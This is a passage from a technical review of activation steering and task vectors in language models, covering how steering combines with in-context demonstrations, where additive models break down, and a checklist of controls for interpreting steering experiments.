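Steering towards the persona adds the same 3.0 to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 27 percentage points with no demonstrations, 60 with one and 10 with two. Someone who looked only at the probabilities might conclude that demonstrations first amplify steering and then interfere with it.

*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which steered models as they generated text in languages with little training data, has the same problem. For most models, steering helped less with few-shot prompts than with zero-shot ones, although Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B were exceptions. The paper suggests that the examples in the prompt had already moved the models in the same direction as the vector, but a ceiling on the scores could also produce this pattern.

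In the table, steering has the same effect as one demonstration, so the example can't show whether the vector changes the prior or acts like an extra demonstration. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes something close to the second possibility for task vectors. We can distinguish the two because demonstrations have diminishing returns. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, and suppose a vector adds 3 to the log-odds when there are no demonstrations, as nine demonstrations would. If the vector changes the prior, it will also add 3 when there are 16 demonstrations. If it acts like nine more demonstrations, it will add only 1, because the evidence will rise from $\sqrt{16} = 4$ to $\sqrt{25} = 5$.

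### How well the formula predicts behaviour

As the researchers added demonstrations, the persona's answers were rare at first, became common over a fairly short range (on a logarithmic scale), and then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. Steering towards the persona made this rise happen with fewer demonstrations, and steering away made it happen with more. The frequency of the persona's answers also followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength varied within a moderate range. For Llama-3.1-8B, this range was up to 3 in either direction for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and up to 1.5 for the other two personas.

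The formula also gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than the alternative:

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $b = -6$, this crossover is at 36 demonstrations. A steering push of 3 lowers it to 9. A modest change in steering strength can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly if the prompt is already near the crossover.

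For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to average probabilities at 29 of the strengths. They left out up to three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results for those. The table shows the correlations between predictions and measurements.

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
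| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |

The correlation was 0.87 for traits the model already favours, such as an interest in science, and 0.96 for sentiment classification with reassigned labels. Steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, so there was no joint curve to predict.

The formula accounts for up to 725 averages with only four numbers, which is a real achievement. But most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the researchers never tested the formula on a number of demonstrations left out of the fit. A high correlation is also easier to get when the probabilities run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A harder test would be to fit the formula only to runs with no steering and runs with no demonstrations, then predict the results of all the runs with both steering and demonstrations.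 The researchers also did not fit the alternative in which steering acts like extra demonstrations, so the correlations don't show that their formula is better.

### What carries over to word-level tasks

The persona vectors come from contrasting answers rather than few-shot prompts, so they are not task vectors in the sense used so far. They also shift a preference between two answers the model can easily give, whereas a vector for antonyms or capitals has to make the model produce a different word for each query.

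When Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues put demonstrations before the contrasting answers and rescaled the resulting vectors to equal length, these vectors steered less strongly than those made without demonstrations. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found the opposite on a knowledge task, where task vectors made from more demonstrations gave higher accuracy. The subtraction used to make the steering vectors may explain the difference, because if the same demonstrations precede both answers in a pair, subtracting one average from the other removes much of what the demonstrations contributed.

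Contrast vectors can also point in very different directions and have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from seven types of prompt, including some with five demonstrations. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no type consistently steered better than the others.

The design and the use of log-odds carry over. A researcher could add an antonym vector at several strengths to prompts with 0, 1, 2 or more demonstrations and record the log-odds of "small" against all other words. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of the demonstrations' contributions, which makes an additive result plausible, though later layers might not preserve the additivity. Under the Bayesian formula, the vector raises the prior of a stored task. An invented code has no stored task,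 so a successful joint fit for it would need another explanation.

### The same curve without beliefs

The formula can hold even if the model has no beliefs about personas. Suppose that demonstrations shift a hidden state $h$ by $\Delta(N)$, steering adds $m v$, and the later layers act roughly linearly. For some fixed vector $u$, the difference between the scores of the two answers is then

$$u \cdot \big(h + \Delta(N) + m v\big) = u \cdot h + u \cdot \Delta(N) + m\,(u \cdot v)$$

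Because a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, this difference equals the log-odds. The three terms correspond to the prior, the evidence and the steering term, but the derivation does not require Bayesian inference. Gradient descent or pattern matching could also produce $\Delta(N)$.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that in a simplified language model, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. They assume that the model has learned its training probabilities perfectly and that the steering vector is a difference between two averages. Their experiments on eleven real models mostly showed the same shape. An S-shaped response to steering is therefore weak evidence for the belief account.

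The exponent $\alpha$ weakens the Bayesian interpretation further, because the researchers introduced it to match observations rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule.

A formula with only two options, the persona and its absence, is also too simple for related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the emotions in a story after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Concepts that were closer together in a map of the model's ratings tended to affect each other more, with a correlation of 0.65 between distance and steering effect. This fits a Bayesian account with many related concepts, but describing the effect of steering in such an account takes more than one number.

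### Where the additive rule breaks down

At large strengths, more steering stops helping. In the persona experiment, the probability of the persona's answer returned to 50%, even with many demonstrations in the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers rescale hidden states before using them. Once a steering vector is large enough, only its direction matters. For example, adding 100 times the vector (0, 3, 1) to the hidden state (2, −1, 0) gives (2, 299, 100), which points in almost the same direction as the vector. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

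This would also explain why the probability settles at 50%. If the model gives "Yes" the same probability for every question, and "Yes" is the persona's answer half the time, the average probability of the persona's answer must be 50%, however high the probability of "Yes" is. A return to 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model has become uncertain about the persona.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied the same Gemma and Qwen models at the same layers, with psychopathy as one of their tests. The log-odds rose in a straight line at small strengths, then bent, and finally flattened. This confirms the linear part of the earlier result and adds a description of its limits:

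$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (a\,m + \beta)\,D(m) + b$$

Here $\beta$ is the contribution of the unsteered hidden state, and $D(m)$ is a factor that falls towards zero as steering moves the hidden state away from the states the model normally produces. For difference-of-means vectors on psychopathy, the formula fit with an $R^2$ of 0.97 in Gemma and 0.98 in Qwen. The close fit is less surprising because the decay factor has separate settings for positive and negative strengths, which make the formula much more flexible. Xu and colleagues did not vary the number of demonstrations, but their formula suggests that strong steering should weaken the effect of any demonstrations that act through the hidden state, because $D(m)$ also multiplies $\beta$.

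*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations and the steering strength separately. For broad targets, a few demonstrations often gave most of the benefit. Stronger steering increased the presence of the target concept, but beyond a moderate strength the models wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well.

### Measurements that could separate the accounts

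The most direct test is whether steering adds the same amount to the log-odds at every number of demonstrations. A researcher could add a term $\delta\, m N^{1-\alpha}$ to the formula and estimate $\delta$, which should be zero if steering only changes the prior and negative if steering acts like extra demonstrations with diminishing returns. Xiong and colleagues' identity gives another reason to expect a negative value. Demonstrations take some of each head's attention away from the rest of the prompt, so they should weaken any part of the steering effect that reaches the answer through those other tokens.

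All the demonstrations in the persona experiment agreed with the persona, so adding contradictory ones would test the evidence term. If three-quarters agree and one-quarter disagree, the theory behind the formula predicts evidence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, which keeps growing, so the model should approach certainty as the prompt gets longer. If the model instead averages its demonstrations, it should stay near 75%, as the small GPT-2 model in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* suggests.

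Demonstrations can also differ in how surprising they are. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) studied the choice between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". A language model that has read one of these structures is more likely to use it. The same researchers had earlier found that this effect is larger when the structure is unusual for the verb, as one would expect if the model learns more from larger errors.

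They made vectors from prompts containing several sentences with the same verb and structure, and added them to new sentences without those examples. From layer 15 of Llama-2-13B onwards, the vectors shifted the model towards the right structure for all 22 verbs tested. But they did not reproduce the effect of surprise, where real examples push the model further towards a structure when the verb rarely takes it. Vectors for the "to" structure had a larger effect when they came from verbs that usually take it.

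The vectors did contain information about the mismatch between verb and structure, and editing that information changed the model's preferences in the predicted way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adding a vector reproduces only part of in-context learning. They took the vectors only at the verb, before the rest of the sentence reveals its structure, so vectors from a later token might work better. Their result is stronger evidence that vectors and real examples have different effects than it is for one theory over another, because a Bayesian learner can also update more after a surprising observation.

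A final test would pair a steered prompt that has few demonstrations with an unsteered prompt that has many, chosen so that the model gives the persona's answer the same probability under both. If the two prompts produce the same belief, the model should also respond alike to open questions not used in the matching. The researcher could compare the full output distributions with the divergence measure that Kwon and colleagues propose for task vectors. There is some reason to expect a difference, because *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that the strength of a prompt's effect varies from token to token, and common steering methods do not reproduce this variation.

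## Judging what a steering result establishes

A model can reach the same answer in different ways when it is steered with a vector and when it is given real examples in the prompt. If adding a vector makes the model continue "big →" with "small", several claims about the vector could be true, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. The vector changes the output | Run the model with and without it |
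| 2. The direction matters, not only the size | Add other vectors of the same length |
| 3. The model's own activation has the same effect | Patch in the activation from a few-shot run, and shrink the vector to the size of the natural change |
| 4. Later layers use the inserted value by the task's rule | Change the query or the next step, and check that the answer changes as the rule requires |
| 5. The model relies on it in few-shot runs | Remove it and measure few-shot accuracy |
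| 6. No other vector would do | Look for different vectors with the same effect |

These claims are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest. The third is about sufficiency and the fifth is about necessity, so either can be true without the other.

Most studies of task vectors concentrate on the first claim. Yang and colleagues, for example, count a task vector as successfully formed if the model does about as well with it as with demonstrations, and better than with neither. A vector that leads the model to produce the right opposite for many queries also passes a weak version of the fourth test, because the later layers must combine the vector with each query. In the strong version, the experimenter knows which value the edit wrote and what the model should do with it next.

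### Editing a state that the model goes on to use

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that allows the strong version. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves among eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state has a region (one of four letters) and a phase (P or R). The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order.

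The researchers then changed the hidden state of a phase letter at layer 12. They took the difference between the average hidden states for the two phases, kept only the part in a 16-dimensional subspace, and added it. The printed letter stayed the same. Suppose the letter is P and the edit changes the internal value to R:

| Next move | Answer without the edit | Answer if the model uses the edited phase | Answer if the edit only favours R |
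|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the phase | P | R | R |
| Switches the phase | R | P | R |

The next phase matched the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another with different phase rules. After edits in random subspaces, it matched in about 2%. When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the model followed the actual move 57 and 68 percentage points more often than the alternative in the two versions. When they inserted hidden states from real sequences that had continued with the opposite letter, the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and the old continuation in the rest.

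Agreement was even higher for Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. Models that trained on the same sequences but wrote only the final state stayed at chance. When Qwen wrote its own trace, agreement was 66% and 90%, counting only traces that were correct up to the edit.

This is strong evidence for the fourth claim, but the setting is favourable. The edited value is also the letter printed at that token, so the edit is close to making the model misread a letter. A task inferred from demonstrations isn't printed at any token, and nobody knows what rule the model should use to update it.

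A function vector for the first version of the task produced the target phase in 64% of new cases, not far below the state edit's 80%. But only 6–13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace, and its cosine similarity to the state edit was 0.25. Two edits can therefore have similar effects on behaviour while changing the hidden state in mostly different ways, though later layers might still convert the function vector into the same phase information.

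### Comparing function vectors with natural activations

Shih and colleagues tested the second and third claims on past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted vectors into prompts with ten shuffled-label demonstrations, each paired with a matching prompt that had correct labels and the same query. They chose a layer and strength at which function vectors worked well: layer 7 at 15 times the original vector in Qwen, and layer 8 at 10 times in Llama.

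On 64 new prompts per model, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of another answer from the same task. They compared each gain in this difference with the gain from a reference patch, which replaces the last token's hidden state after every remaining layer with the corresponding state from the correct prompt. The natural change in the table is the difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' hidden states at the chosen layer.

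| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations at all remaining layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change, same length | 61% | 9% |
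| Function vector for another task, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction, same length | 18% | −32% |

The third claim fails in both models. The natural activation has almost no effect at the chosen layer, and the effective vectors are 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. The reference patch is almost guaranteed to succeed because it includes the last layer, which determines the prediction, so it largely reproduces the output of the correct run.

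The second claim holds in Llama, where only the right function vector had a clear effect. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked about as well as the right one. The measure may partly explain this, because both candidate answers are past-tense verbs. After "jump", any vector that increases the influence of the query could favour "jumped" over "walked" without conveying the past tense.

Steering might still work by setting off a task representation in later layers. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector $v$ at the usual layer and subtracted it further on. If $r$ is everything the layers in between added in response, the result is

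$$h + v + r - v = h + r$$

If $r$ contained the task, the effect should survive subtracting $v$. The test covered seven vectors in each model, drawn from four tasks. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction was delayed until layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. The test therefore found no sign that the models quickly turn the vector into a task state of their own. This is not decisive, because subtracting such a long vector is a strong intervention. If the layers in between had already removed part of $v$, subtracting all of it would push the model away from the task.

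In a further test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, 0 or 1. Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the same effect when label 1 is correct. The researchers separated two components:

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

A vector that encoded "choose the correct answer" could have $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, giving $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. A vector that favoured label 0 whichever label was correct could have $g_0 = g_1 = 1$, giving $S = 0$ and $T = 1$. The measured $S$ was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama, so this component favoured the wrong label in both models. $T$ was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama. These results rule out a general signal for the correct answer, but they are weak evidence about a signal for "translate into Spanish", because that instruction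 gives a model no reason to prefer either label.

The main comparison covers only one task and one layer in each of two models, and Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked there. The comparison shows that a function vector can work without reproducing the natural activation at its layer, but not how often this happens.

### Why a one-layer patch worked in 2023

Hendel and colleagues found that patching one natural hidden state kept 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while Shih and colleagues got less than 2% of the reference gain. The two experiments differ in several ways:

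| | Hendel and colleagues | Shih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that receives the patch | Zero-shot | Ten demonstrations with shuffled labels |
| Prompt that supplies it | Demonstrations and a dummy query | Correct demonstrations and the same query |
| Layer | The best one for patching | One at which function vectors steer well |
| Measure | Whether the top answer is correct | Preference for the right answer over another of the same type |

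The choice of layer probably matters most. The heads that supply Shih's function vectors are in layers 16–18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, well after the patches at layers 7 and 8. If those heads carry the task information to the last token, that token's hidden state contains little of it at layers 7 and 8. This would explain both the failed patch and the small natural change. Hendel's patches also had little effect at layers that were too early.

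The prompt and the measure could account for part of the gap. When a patch is made into a zero-shot prompt, its measured effect includes supplying the format and the kind of answer. Shih's shuffled-label prompts already supply both, and a comparison between two past-tense verbs measures neither. Later heads can also reintroduce information from the shuffled demonstrations after the patch. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Hendel's patches usually overrode demonstrations of a different task.

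A researcher could settle most of this by patching the correct activation into both kinds of prompt, at every layer of both models, and scoring the results with both measures. If the patch worked in Qwen after layer 18, the two findings would be compatible, and the factor of 77 would mostly reflect the choice of an early layer.

### Dormant pathways

A steering vector much larger than the change in activations that examples in the prompt normally produce may affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen even with a change of normal size when a patch replaces only part of an activation.

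Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes the hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

Patching a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third number is still 1. The output changed because the patch used the variation in the first number to activate the second, which is a dormant pathway. This can make the direction appear to be where the network stores its input.

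Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just as John hands something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction to make the model prefer "John" when they patched along it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The table shows how much of the preference for the correct name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

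| What they patched | Feed-forward network, layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the feed-forward network, changing the activation along one direction had a sizeable effect, although replacing the whole activation did not. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction there even after replacing the network's weights with random ones. Patching the hidden state is less prone to this problem, because every update to a token passes through that state and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

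Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part of a direction, which cannot affect the output, is a poor check because it can reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, the faithful direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

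That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale the remainder to length one, as the standard patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction's remainder differs only in length, so after rescaling, that direction also passes the check. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this small network, and the objection still holds in a different form.

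Wu and colleagues also note that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a job, so a partial shift from one of them matters. Both groups agree that such directions are common in feed-forward layers, but Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about distributed representations rather than illusions. The failed patch of the whole layer is strong evidence against that layer having a role in what the model normally does. The layer might contain two useful signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is probably uncommon.

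Hendel's method replaces the whole hidden state, so this problem doesn't arise. It is more likely with patches of small subspaces and vectors trained on correct answers.

### Removing the vector from a few-shot run

The fifth claim requires an intervention in the opposite direction. If $\hat{v}$ is the vector rescaled to length one, a researcher can remove its direction from a few-shot hidden state:

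$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

For example, removing the direction (0, 1, 0) from the vector (2, 3, 1) leaves (2, 0, 1). Zero may be an unusual value for that component, so replacing it with the component's average on shuffled-label prompts is safer. Few-shot accuracy should then fall more than accuracy on unrelated tasks, and more than it falls when the same is done to a random direction.

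So far, the best evidence that models rely on the source of a task vector comes from removing whole attention heads. If removal doesn't hurt performance, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to reach the answer. Makelov and colleagues describe earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers disabled another component.

### Different vectors with the same effect

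Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the output scores for a prompt $x$ are approximately

$$o(x) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

where $o_0(x)$ are the scores without steering and $J(x)$ is a matrix of the rates at which the scores change with the hidden state. If another vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. For instance, if the scores depended only on the first two of three hidden numbers, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) would be interchangeable.

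The proof is weaker than it looks because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. A direction that has no effect on one prompt may matter on another. A vector is equivalent only if it works on all of them. Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2 small's hidden state that no later component uses, and found none.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random unit vectors perpendicular to the steering vector and scored the generated text with classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both below 0.2, their threshold for a negligible effect.

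However, the raw outputs were far from identical. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it shifted the next-token scores 54–105% as much as steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was only 47–73% of the shift from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But we would expect about 71% if the model responded equally to every direction, because replacing a vector with an unrelated one of equal length moves the hidden state about 1.41 times as far as adding a vector of that length. In Qwen, the ratio was 67–73%.

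The experiments therefore support only the weaker conclusion that different vectors can have about the same effect on a measured trait. This still undermines the sixth claim, as do the results from function vectors built from different sets of heads. Researchers can say that a vector is sufficient for the task, but they need evidence from natural activations before treating its exact direction as the model's representation of the task.

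### What a failed vector shows

A vector may fail because the model has no transferable representation of the task, but there are many other possible reasons. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors in their survey of steering methods, varying the layer, number of heads and strength. Several of the 14 model families showed no improvement even after extensive tuning, and some did worse than without steering.

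Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions about how well internal mechanisms generalise across models. Their results suggest that no single method works on every model, but they don't show that the models in which a method failed lack task representations. A model could spread the same information over many heads or several tokens. The same method can also succeed on a task in one model and fail on it in another. With the best template, Nadaf made the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model capitalise words with 100% accuracy, but reached only 6% in the base version of Mistral.

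Failure to steer a model in its late layers is especially uninformative, because Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had almost no effect there in any of their models. The effect dropped most sharply in the largest models.

Another possibility is that the vector is a poor estimate of the right direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied vectors that contrast desired and unwanted answers, like those in the persona experiment. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

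$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups of activations. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how steeply the model's preference rose with steering strength. Longer vectors raise the ratio and could also steepen the response, but the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences used to compute it, which ignores the vector's length, did almost as well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences agree with each other and the two groups are well separated.

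In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction. This suggests that some vectors fail because they are poorly estimated. Both studies are correlational and use contrasts between answers rather than few-shot prompts. For a task vector, a researcher could compute the ratio from prompts with correct and shuffled labels, and average over more prompts if the ratio is low.

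A direction can be estimated cleanly and still fail to steer the model as intended. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied whether Gemma 3 4B takes different risks after gains and losses that are still on paper than after settled ones. A direction computed from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished the two cases on new prompts. Walsh and Barkett then steered along it at layer 18 while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7–15 francs with positive steering and by 12 francs with negative steering, but a real effect should have changed sign when the steering was reversed.

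Walsh and Barkett included two checks that are useful for any failed vector. They counted how often steering stopped the model from answering in the required format, since unusable answers can hide an effect or be mistaken for one. They also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled. Positive steering raised the share of "settled" answers from 14% to 20%, and negative steering lowered it to 12%, so similar steering had a small effect on a more direct question. The failure is evidence that this direction doesn't control the wager at layer 18, but steering at other layers might give a different result.

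### Checklist of controls

| Control | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Compare the vector with random vectors, vectors for other tasks and vectors from shuffled-label prompts, all of the same length | If only the right vector works, the effect depends on its direction and on more than the format |
| Patch the natural activation at every layer, and test the vector at the size of the natural change | If the patch works, the model's own activation is sufficient at that layer. If only an enlarged vector works, the vector controls the output but may not represent anything the model normally computes |
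| Whenever a patch covers only a subspace, patch the whole activation too | If both work, a dormant pathway is a less likely explanation |
| Change the query or the next step in a way that has a known correct result | If the answer changes accordingly, later layers use the inserted value by the task's rule |
| Repeat the test in a new format and a new language | If the vector still works, its effect is not tied to the original prompts |
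| Remove the direction from few-shot runs, and compare with removing a random one | If accuracy falls on this task in particular, the model relies on the direction |
| Build a second vector from different heads or prompts | If it works equally well but points elsewhere, the exact direction has no special status |
| If the vector fails, check few-shot accuracy, all layers, several strengths, the share of usable answers, and a task on which the method is known to work | If all of these are satisfactory, this kind of vector is not sufficient for the task in this model |
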